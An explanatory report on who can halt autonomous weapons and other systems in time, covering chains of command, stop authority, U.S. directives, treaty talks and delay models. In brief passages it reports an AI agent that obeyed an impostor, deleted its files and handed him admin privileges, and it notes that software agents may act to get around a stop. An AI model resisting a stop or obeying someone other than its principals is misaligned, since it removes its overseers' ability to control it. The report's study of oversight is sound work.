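# Who can stop an autonomous system in time: human authority, chains of command and delay

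## What it takes to stop a system that acts by itself

An autonomous system acts on its surroundings without a person approving each act. Armed forces use drones, missiles and ship-defence guns that work this way. Companies and public services use driverless cars, automatic plant controls and software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other programs. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. An engagement runs from the detection of a target to the weapon's effect on it. Many autonomous systems have some means of halting them, but whether a halt comes in time depends largely on who notices that something has gone wrong and who holds *stop authority*, the recognised power to halt a system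 or an attack already under way.

In an invented case, a brigade sends an armed drone against a warehouse full of enemy ammunition. The drone carries a picture of the building and flies to whatever matches it. A school two streets short of the warehouse has the same long grey roof, and the drone turns towards the school, a minute and a half away. An infantry sergeant with binoculars on a nearby hill sees it turn. Her radio reaches her own company headquarters. The drone's operator is in a command post thirty kilometres away, watching a symbol on a map, and its position looks about right to him. He may abort an approved strike only if the brigade's duty officer says so.

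### Five jobs

Turning the drone away involves five jobs: noticing the error, judging it, holding stop authority, passing the order on, and carrying it out. The sergeant has noticed the error. Judging it is harder, because from her hill she can't know which building the brigade meant to hit, or whether the drone will attack the school or fly over it. The staff who hold the target file could judge it if they knew what she had seen. The duty officer has stop authority. Someone then has to pass his order to the operator, who carries it out by pressing a key. The drone still has to receive the signal and pull away.

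One person can do all of this. A driver, for example, can brake for a child without asking permission or sending a message. When the jobs are split between different people, each handoff requires a message, which takes time and can get lost.

Industrial accidents show that noticing a problem, judging it correctly and having the authority to stop the system are separate jobs. The law professor Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, that killed four workers at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. Alarms had sounded in the control room, and the staff noticed the high pressure but wrongly blamed it on a long-standing problem with condensate in the pipework. California's rule for oil refineries, which followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, deliberately separates noticing a problem from the authority to act on it.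 Any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

All five jobs can also go undone even when anyone present could do them. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, though any of them could have pressed a marked stop button nearby. He died ten days later.

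*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) divides control more coarsely, into sensing, decision-making and intervention. That is probably enough for a single machine, but in an organisation it obscures two of the gaps that matter most here. The person best able to judge an error often lacks the authority to order a stop, and the person who orders it rarely operates the controls.

### In, on and out of the loop

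Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe the human role in terms of a *loop*, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that a system runs through. The term dates back to at least 1965, when a review for NASA sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without (DiNapoli, *The End of the Loop*, 2026). The definitions now in wide use come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). With a human *in the loop*, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it does both by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. With humans *out of the loop*, it does both without any human input.

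When nobody sends a message, a weapon with a human in the loop holds its fire, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) bases its formal definition of "on the loop" on this default: the process always produces a decision if left alone, but a person can prevent, change or override it. The attraction of having humans on the loop is speed. DiNapoli reports that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led the U.S. Northern Command, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop so that its decisions could keep pace.

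These labels mean little unless they refer to a specific decision. An attack involves decisions to launch the weapon, select the target, attack it, and abort if something goes wrong. An article in Providence gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile, which flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and steers itself to the target. A human is in the loop for the release but not for the interception. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* splits targeting into defining, selecting and engaging. With naval mines, programmers define the sounds that will set a mine off, and the mine then selects and engages targets without them.

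The invented drone has a human in a different place for almost every decision.

| Decision | What happens | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|
| Launching | The brigade approves the strike and the operator launches | In the loop |
| Selecting the building | The drone matches roofs against its picture | Out of the loop |
| Attacking | The drone dives unless the operator aborts | On the loop |
| Aborting | Nothing changes until the operator presses the key | In the loop |

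The last row is less reassuring than it may look, because losing radio contact leaves the weapon idle only if the attack needs human approval. If the abort needs approval instead, the attack goes ahead. Designers can also let the machine help decide when to abort, and the U.S. Department of Defense directive has a similar requirement: a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or seek new input from an operator. A check on time and area alone would not save the school, which is two streets from the right building and on the way to it.

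The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended U.S. Navy ships since 1980, has been given several labels. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that a person normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. *Warfare* (2026) groups it with out-of-the-loop systems because a human's ability to monitor and react falls so far short of the machine's. Human Rights Watch had already counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but supervises too little to matter. The label depends on whether the test is that an override exists or that someone could use it in time, and only the second test helps determine whether a person can stop the weapon.

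Marketing adds to the confusion. The arms maker Anduril has advertised its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the company's chief executive described a stricter arrangement in a 2023 interview, saying that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort.

Some specialists would stop describing human control in terms of a "loop". Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, would speak of human judgement instead, because he says an accountable person always authorises the use of force. He imagines a missile with AI targeting that a commander authorises and an operator launches. It then finds its own target where no radio works, so nobody can overrule it after launch. His account settles who answers for the strike,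 but it doesn't help anyone stop it, since a commander can be fully responsible for a weapon that he can no longer call back. DiNapoli, a U.S. Army lawyer, objects that the term "loop" sets no minimum human contribution and draws attention away from earlier decisions. He would replace it with "meaningful human control". Horowitz notes that the U.S. government has consistently opposed that phrase because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

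*Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop, which lets a person change what a system does, from an information loop, which only keeps the person aware of it. The sergeant is in an information loop because she knows more about the drone's error than anyone else in the brigade but can't control the drone.

### Orders, and the moment they stop working

To have any effect, the sergeant's knowledge must travel through the *chain of command*, the ordered line of people who pass along orders and reports. A-CAPP's *chain of command*, a glossary entry from Michigan State University, describes instructions flowing down the line and accountability flowing up it. The drone's operator is in a different unit, so unless somebody has set up a direct channel, the sergeant's warning must go up from her company to a headquarters that both units share and then down to the operator.

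*Delegated authority*, which a superior gives to a lower level in advance to use without asking again, can shorten that route. Before the launch, the duty officer could have told the operator to abort on any report of a wrong building. The operator would then have held stop authority himself, which would have removed one conversation from the minute and a half. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points out that a hierarchy of control and a chain of decisions lead up to the deployment of any such weapon, and those earlier decisions are the natural place to settle who may call it off.

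The duty officer might prefer to *redirect* the drone, which means changing its target, area or task without shutting it down. To stop the drone, he needs to believe that the school is the wrong target, but to redirect it to the warehouse, he must also be sure that the warehouse is still the right target and that the drone will recognise it this time. Approval for a target can quickly become outdated. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks seen from the air twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is uncertain whether the original approval still covers hunting them one by one.

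Every attack also has a *point of no return*, after which no order can prevent the harm. Horowitz's imagined missile reaches it at launch. The drone reaches it later but still before impact, because the abort signal has to arrive while the drone has enough height and speed left to miss the school. The duty officer could therefore give the correct order before the drone hits the school and still be too late to prevent it.

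### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" misleads lawmakers because it names a device, when stopping a system is something institutions do under rules about who may act and on what grounds. He asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a dangerous system, and the brigade's has a different weakness on each.

The technical means of stopping a system determine what people can halt, from where, how quickly, and with what collateral harm. The drone's only abort key is thirty kilometres from the only person who can see the problem. If pressing it makes the drone climb and circle, the drone is harmless for a while, but if it cuts the motor, the warhead falls on the town.

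In the brigade, only the duty officer may order a stop. The drawback of giving more people this authority is that any of them could stop a strike that was going well. Washington's transit authority faced the same choice with its escalators. At first it kept quiet about the stop buttons, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

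The duty officer has to decide whether one radio call is enough evidence to justify a stop or whether he wants video first. Waiting for video may use up the time he has, but acting on any radio call would let an enemy with a captured handset call off attacks. Perez cites an AI agent that too readily obeyed a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed him its administrative privileges.

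It is easy to confuse the evidence for a warning with the standing of the person who gives it. The sergeant can see a school, while the operator can see a symbol in roughly the right place. If the staff trust the screen over a junior soldier from another unit, her report won't stop the strike, even though it is true. "That's the wrong building" might stop the strike if a trained artillery observer said it, but achieve nothing if it came from a shopkeeper on the telephone.

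Good answers to three of these questions don't make up for a bad answer to the fourth. Perez warns that the actor with authority to halt an AI agent may lack the technical means, while the actor best placed to see the danger has neither means nor authority. His description also fits the brigade.

He also distinguishes four kinds of stop. A *simple stop*, such as an escalator's button, halts one machine immediately. It is generally safe, and anyone present can use it. A *sequenced shutdown* stops a chemical plant or similar process in a set order, because an abrupt halt could cause a runaway reaction or a toxic leak. A *networked stop*, as on a railway, requires several people and machines to coordinate, because halting one train changes what the trains around it can safely do. A *stop of software agents* must involve developers, cloud services and users, none of whom can halt the whole system,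 and the system may act to get around the stop.

The drone over the school is the closest parallel to the railway. On current trains in Britain, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes. The driver decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform. The sergeant's radio works in much the same way, and like the passenger, she can't tell whether anyone has understood. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a carriage filling with smoke pulled the alarm and saw no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track.

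## Who may stop or redirect a weapon system

In the invented brigade, the duty officer approves the strike and is also the only person who may call it off. Commanders can divide those powers differently. They can approve every attack themselves, let attacks go ahead unless they object, or set limits in advance and leave the decisions inside them to subordinates. They can also let anyone involved call a halt. As instructions to the drone's operator, the four arrangements might read like this:

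| Arrangement | Instruction to the operator | If no further message arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | "Attack only a target that the duty officer has approved." | No attack |
| Command by negation | "Report your target, then attack unless the duty officer forbids it." | The attack goes ahead |
| Authority delegated within limits | "Attack any ammunition store inside this square until 14:00." | Attacks go ahead inside the square until 14:00 |
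| Open stop authority | "Break off if anyone on this channel calls an abort." | An attack already under way continues |

Open stop authority doesn't settle who may start an attack, so commanders can combine it with any of the other arrangements.

### Approving, forbidding and delegating

When a named commander approves each attack, everyone knows whose decision it was, but waiting for approval causes delay, especially when the commander is far from the fighting. In *Putting the Enemy Back in CAS*, Brady, a U.S. Air Force major, describes an air strike based on a real one from the American-led campaign against Islamic State. An aircrew had found an enemy convoy forty kilometres from the nearest friendly troops, yet ground staff hundreds of kilometres away controlled the strike closely by satellite radio. Brady thinks the staff were misapplying procedures meant for attacks close to their own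 soldiers. The aircrew could at least look at the convoy and hold their bombs if something seemed wrong, whereas an autonomous weapon would be subject to the same delay without that last check.

Approval also depends on a working radio link, so jamming gives armies a reason to do without approval. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight and detonate on impact even after losing the signal. By then, nobody could call off the attack. Just Security also describes the V2U, a weapon Russia deployed in February 2025 that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator where jamming blocks the radio.

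Under *command by negation*, a subordinate or a machine reports an intended attack and goes ahead without waiting for approval, unless a superior forbids it. Navies use this arrangement to defend groups of ships against air attack, because one commander can't approve every shot in time. The commander still has to follow the reports closely enough to object, and if twenty arrive in a minute, he has three seconds for each. If he is silent, the subordinate can't tell whether he agrees, is busy with another report or has a failed radio, and will fire in every case.

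With *authority delegated in advance*, the subordinate needn't send a message as long as the attack stays within limits of area, time and target. Crewed aircraft sometimes work this way in close air support (air attacks near friendly troops). A controller on the ground can clear a pilot for several attacks at once under what American doctrine calls Type 3 control. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), the controller asks for the destruction of all enemy scout cars and soldiers in the vicinity. The pilot can still look at each vehicle before attacking it, but an autonomous weapon given the same task has to rely on its sensors.

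Delegation fails when the situation changes but an attack still falls within the order's limits. If families take shelter in an empty ammunition store at noon, the order in the table still allows the drone to attack the building until 14:00. Limits on the type of target can also be looser than they sound. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radar transmitters without an operator choosing the individual radar.

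A United Nations report in 2021 described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drones had attacked supply convoys and retreating troops with no data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, rejects that account and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. If the analysts are right, the commander had delegated every decision after launch to the drones, and no one could have called off an attack, however many people in the force had the authority to stop it.

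### Why more people may stop an attack than start one

In close air support, a force can limit who may authorize an attack while still letting many people stop one. Several people may share the radio channel to an aircraft. Where that could cause confusion, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want the controller to tell the crew who has control. In one sample briefing, a controller in the command post has control, while an observer with an infantry company only shares the channel.

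Calling off an attack involves much less procedure. An arriving crew gives the controller a seven-item summary that begins with the mission number and ends with an *abort code*. On a secure radio no code is necessary, and the standard call is "abort" three times. On an unsecured radio the crew should pass a code, which the controller reads back to confirm it. The 2014 edition, which the Joint Chiefs replaced in 2019, also added guidance on aborting after a weapon is launched.

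According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, anyone taking part in the attack can call an abort, and all of them must know the code. This is a practitioner's account, so it carries less authority than doctrine. It also mostly concerns pilots, who break off when they hear the call. The practice would work for an autonomous weapon only if an operator with a working abort key were listening on the channel, or if the weapon could receive the call itself.

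The case for letting more people stop an attack than start one is that a needless abort usually means only a few minutes' delay and another pass, while nobody can undo a wrong attack. Suppose that wrongly stopping does harm C and wrongly continuing does harm H. Someone who puts the probability that the attack is wrong at p does less harm on average by stopping it whenever p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or p is greater than C / (C + H). If hitting a school would be ninety-nine times as bad as leaving an ammunition store intact for another hour, any suspicion above 1 per cent justifies an abort. When a gun is defending a ship against a missile, a wrong stop could kill the crew, so C may be as large as H and mild doubt would not justify ceasing fire.

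The number of people who hold each power also matters. Suppose ten people are following an attack, and each has a one-in-five chance of spotting a mistake. If any of them may call an abort, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If each also has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, the group will break off nearly 10 per cent of good attacks. If the same ten people could each open fire, again with a 1 per cent chance of error, at least one would launch a wrong attack nearly 10 per cent of the time. A force can tolerate breaking off that many good attacks far more easily than launching that many wrong ones. These calculations assume that people err independently. Ten people watching the same blurred video will tend to miss the same things, such as a school, so the 89 per cent figure is probably too high.

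Open stop authority lets anyone call off a strike, but in practice only people who are on the right channel and know the code can use it. The sergeant on the hill has neither. The code prevents an enemy who has only found the frequency from calling off strikes, but it also prevents her from doing so. The brigade could have given her company the code before launch, but more copies would have given the enemy more chances to capture one.

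Redirecting a weapon means stopping one attack and starting another. It makes sense to let the sergeant call for the stop, but to leave choosing a new target or resuming an aborted attack to someone authorized to approve targets. If anyone could restart an attack that someone else had stopped, two people who disagreed about the building could keep countermanding each other until the drone ran out of fuel or hit something.

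### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons defines three overlapping classes. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't, so a drone ordered to hunt every tank of one model would not be semi-autonomous. An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets by itself. Some autonomous weapons are also *operator-supervised*, meaning they are designed to let an operator intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

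Only the operator-supervised class is defined as requiring that an operator be able to stop the weapon. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that make the seeker likely to find only the selected targets. This class gets the lightest treatment, even though the crew may be unable to recall such a missile. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

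US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, but it doesn't define the phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. The vagueness is sensible for a department that owns both ship-defence guns and long-range missiles, but it also makes the standard easy to meet, since almost any arrangement is appropriate in some circumstances.

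The rules on controls are more specific. The screen and controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, show the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. One of the department's ethical principles for AI also requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. In the brigade, the operator's map symbol showed him where the drone was but not which roof it had matched. If the display had shown him the matched roof, he might have learned what the sergeant knew without a radio call.

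The armed services must certify that training prepares operators to exercise appropriate judgement, and must review that training periodically. The rule also covers commanders, who, like operators, must understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. Before a weapon enters service, officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour. Reprogramming can prevent harm in later uses of the weapon, but new software is unlikely to arrive during a ninety-second flight.

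Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve a weapon before formal development. Before it enters service, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the process if there is an urgent military need.

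Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire at equipment rather than people. Similar exemptions cover weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and those that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The exemption for supervised defensive weapons is understandable, because a ship under missile attack has no better option. But it relies on an operator to intervene when there is least time to do so, and firing at equipment can still kill people, such as the crew of an aircraft.

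The directive gives trained operators the means to switch functions off, but it doesn't specify who in a unit may order them to do so or set a time limit for a stop to take effect. Commanders have to fill those gaps through procedures and rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force.

### The White House memorandum and the new command

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within ninety days, by 3 September, and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The new text must promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", so a revision that follows the order would keep the authority to stop a weapon system with military officers and the people to whom they delegate it.

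The memorandum also defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". This comes close to requiring a way to stop the system, and also covers redirecting it, but it doesn't specify who must have the ability or how fast the correction must work. A brigade might satisfy the definition even if the operator can abort but only the sergeant can see the error.

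In July, while the update was still pending, Just Security suggested tightening the definition of a specific target group and deciding where AI agents belong. Some companies now offer agents that plan and carry out military actions in several steps, and autonomy may come to lie more in the network that connects weapons than in any one weapon. If a planning agent has sent ten drones against ten buildings because of one bad map, an operator who aborts one drone leaves nine still attacking, so someone also needs authority over the plan.

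A new headquarters may complicate the question of who may stop or redirect a weapon system. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new unified combatant command, but the officials running the project wrote that Hegseth could delegate authorities he already has if Congress doesn't pass the legislation. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each of the armed services will also set up its own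 component command.

The effect on the chain of command depends on whether the new headquarters only supplies drones or also uses them in combat. American operational orders run from the president through the defense secretary to a combatant commander, who is often responsible for a region. If the new command builds drones, trains their crews and hands both over to the regional commander, his officers would keep the power to call off a strike. They might even benefit from standard controls and a standard abort call. If the new command ran its own operations inside his region, a soldier who saw a drone go wrong could be in one chain of command and its operator in another, with their nearest shared superior in Washington.

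The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is mainly to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems, which suggests a supply role. It also includes delivering "persistent combat power", a phrase broad enough to cover operations. The early deadlines concern robotics career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. None of the milestones in Vincent's account covers who may halt a system in use.

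### Control, judgement or command

Much of the argument over wording is about whether a person must be able to intervene after a weapon is on its way. Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as a guardian of the law of war, want the law to require "meaningful human control". Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit targets, duration and area, and require supervision that allows people to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. The supervision requirement bears most directly on the school. Human Rights Watch does not accept supervision that exists only in name.

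This position is attractive because it tests what people can do in practice. An abort key that nobody can press in time wouldn't pass. Its weakness is that "meaningful" is as ambiguous as "appropriate", as Just Security notes, and there is no agreement on how much supervision is enough.

Michael Horowitz defends the American standard on the ground that whoever authorises an attack is accountable for it. Precedent also supports him, since armed forces have used homing missiles for decades without supervising them in flight, and a strict duty of control might outlaw weapons that few people object to. But a drone that searches a town for three hours leaves far more time for the facts to change than a missile that flies for a minute towards an aircraft a pilot has just identified. The longer a weapon runs after the last human decision, the less reliable that decision is as a guide to the target,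 and the stronger the case for a working means of stopping the weapon.

*Meaningful Human Command* shifts the focus to commanders and the decisions made before deployment. This has a practical advantage, because commanders have time before launch to decide who may call an abort, on what evidence and over which channel. It is also less vulnerable to jamming, since limits on area and time still apply after the radio fails. However, commanders can't foresee every error, and if the limits allow a strike on a school, only an intervention during the flight can prevent it.

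The brigade would have a decent defence under the American standard because it had a trained operator, an approved target and an abort key. It would probably fail a demanding version of meaningful control, because the person who could see the mistake had no way to reach the person with the key. The demanding version is more useful for stopping the drone, but the American standard is easier to apply to a whole arsenal, which is largely why the Pentagon prefers it.

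### The Geneva talks

Governments had a chance to settle some of this in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

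The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

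*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the final night of talks. A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, believes the result gives Moscow and Washington a veto over any binding rule.

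Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, given that consensus ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Both reactions are fair, because the experts now have a drafting task and an end date, but no government has accepted any new duty to ensure that a weapon can be stopped.

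Russia's argument about existing law has some basis, because the law of war does contain a duty to stop. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, obliges a party to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military one. The United States has never ratified the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take precautions in attack. The word "apparent" is difficult to apply to autonomous weapons because the person who sees the error may not be able to stop the attack. In the sergeant's case, the error is apparent to her but not to anyone who can press the key. Article 57 doesn't specify how quickly her information must reach someone who can, or whether a force may use a weapon that leaves no time for this. A new legal instrument could answer both questions, which is a better argument for creating one than the claim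 that no law applies.

### Whether the manufacturer may have a switch

Everyone discussed so far with a claim to stop authority belongs to the armed forces. The company that made the weapon's software may know something that none of them do, and it would be well placed to notice and judge a fault that affects a whole fleet. For example, its engineers might learn from another customer that the roof-matching program confuses schools with warehouses, and they might be able to disable the program everywhere within minutes.

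The company's engineers would be badly placed to judge a particular attack, because from an office they can't tell whether a drone is about to hit a school or is the only thing protecting a convoy from an ambush. An enemy who broke into the company's systems could also use a remote switch to turn off a whole fleet when it was most needed. Finally, the company answers to its owners and customers rather than to the chain of command that holds an officer accountable for calling off a strike.

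American policy firmly opposes a shutdown switch outside government control. In the White House memorandum, President Trump directed agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear from this wording whether approval could permit a shutdown or only a modification. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, takes the wider interpretation, under which a company could disable a system with prior approval. Agencies should end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they may grant waivers of up to a year.

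The order followed a dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

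According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

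Anthropic wanted limits on use agreed in advance, which are closer to the delegated authority in the table than to an abort key. Neither case was about a company halting a weapon during an attack. In software, however, advance limits are hard to separate from the power to abort. A model that its maker has trained to refuse certain orders may stop an operation without anyone at the company intervening, and the government could well regard that as preventing the model's use.

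A manufacturer can have a workable role in stopping a weapon system without controlling the switch. A weapons contract could separate recommending a stop from ordering one, as California's refinery rule does, by requiring the company to report a dangerous fault immediately to a named officer with authority to ground the fleet. The White House memorandum allows this but doesn't require it. Its public text defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting malfunctions and recovering from them, but never uses the term again. Unless a contract or later guidance names an officer, an engineer who discovers a dangerous fault has no obvious person to call.

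## How much time there is to intervene

An order to stop a weapon passes through five stages. Someone notices the error and reports it, a chain of people relays the message, a transmitter sends the abort signal, and the weapon turns away or shuts down. The order prevents the harm only if

noticing + reporting + relaying + transmitting + halting < time left before the harm.

A *relay* is one transfer of a message from one person or headquarters to the next, including the time each person takes to understand it and decide whether to pass it on. The *time budget* runs from the first sign of error to the point of no return. The first four stages must fit within it because the weapon still needs time to halt before harm occurs.

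In a hypothetical example, a munition is 60 seconds from impact when it turns towards the wrong building. A soldier takes 10 seconds to notice and 15 to report it. Three relays take 20 seconds each, the abort signal takes 2, and the munition needs 5 to turn away. The total is 92 seconds, so the order comes more than half a minute too late. If the soldier could speak directly to the operator, there would be no relays and the whole process would take 32 seconds, leaving 28 to spare.

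Better equipment would barely shorten the delay, because people spend most of it talking to each other. Even if the transmission and the turn were instantaneous, the order would still take 85 seconds.

### When delays vary

Real delays vary widely, even when one person has only one simple thing to do. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency (reported in Claims Journal, 2017). The researchers advised designers to allow for the whole range instead of the average.

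The same advice applies to relays. Suppose each relay still averages 20 seconds, but the times follow an exponential distribution, in which most relays are quick and a few are very slow. The other stages take 32 seconds, so the relays must finish within 28 seconds, or 1.4 times the average for one relay. The chance that three independent relays finish in that time is 1 − e^(−1.4) × (1 + 1.4 + 1.4²/2), or about 17 per cent.

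| Relays | Total time if each relay takes exactly 20 seconds | Chance of arriving in time if relays vary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds | 100% |
| One | 52 seconds | 75% |
| Two | 72 seconds | 41% |
| Three | 92 seconds | 17% |

With one relay, a planner who used only averages would expect the order to arrive with 8 seconds to spare, but it would come too late a quarter of the time. For the order to succeed 95 per cent of the time with three relays, the error would have to become apparent about 158 seconds before impact.

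The exponential distribution is a convenient assumption that isn't based on measurements. It allows some relays to take almost no time, although even a short radio message takes a few seconds. It also treats the relays as independent, but jamming or a confused battle would slow all of them together. Very long delays would then be more common, and even 158 seconds would probably be too little.

### One operator and many drones

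So far the operator has been free to act as soon as the message arrives, but an operator who supervises many drones may be busy with another one. Suppose that twenty drones each need a 20-second decision once every ten minutes on average. One operator is then busy for 400 of every 600 seconds, or 67 per cent of the time. Because the requests come at random and sometimes bunch together, the average request waits 40 seconds before the operator looks at it.

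The standard formula for this wait is s × ρ / (1 − ρ), where s is the average length of a decision and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. The wait grows very quickly as ρ approaches 1. The last column below shows how often the wait alone would use up the 28 seconds to spare in the munition example with no relays.

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait | Chance of waiting more than 28 seconds |
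|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 10 seconds | 13% |
| 20 | 67% | 40 seconds | 42% |
| 25 | 83% | 100 seconds | 66% |
| 28 | 93% | 280 seconds | 85% |

Increasing the number of drones from 20 to 28 makes the average wait for the operator seven times as long. At 30, requests arrive as fast as the operator can handle them, and the queue grows without limit.

This model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that decision times follow an exponential distribution, and that a single operator handles requests in the order they arrive, however long the queue. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) applied it at NASA to a remote pilot who handles radio calls for several air taxis. They call the assumptions "quite restrictive" but defend them as a reasonable approximation. They also cite research in which remote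 pilots performed worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, a level the invented operator would reach with twenty-one drones.

Their measurements suggest that the model can exaggerate the wait. In simulations with four aircraft, radio calls averaged 14.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 5.8 seconds, so their lengths varied much less than an exponential distribution implies. If the lengths of drone decisions were equally regular, the average wait would be about 23 seconds with twenty drones and 162 seconds with twenty-eight. The assumption of random arrival is more dangerous, because faults in a fleet often share a cause. If one bad map sends five drones towards the wrong buildings at once, the last of them waits 80 seconds even if the operator was idle beforehand.

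The 20 seconds must also include the time an operator needs to work out what a drone is doing after attending to another. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, count this time among the waits that limit how many drones one person can control.

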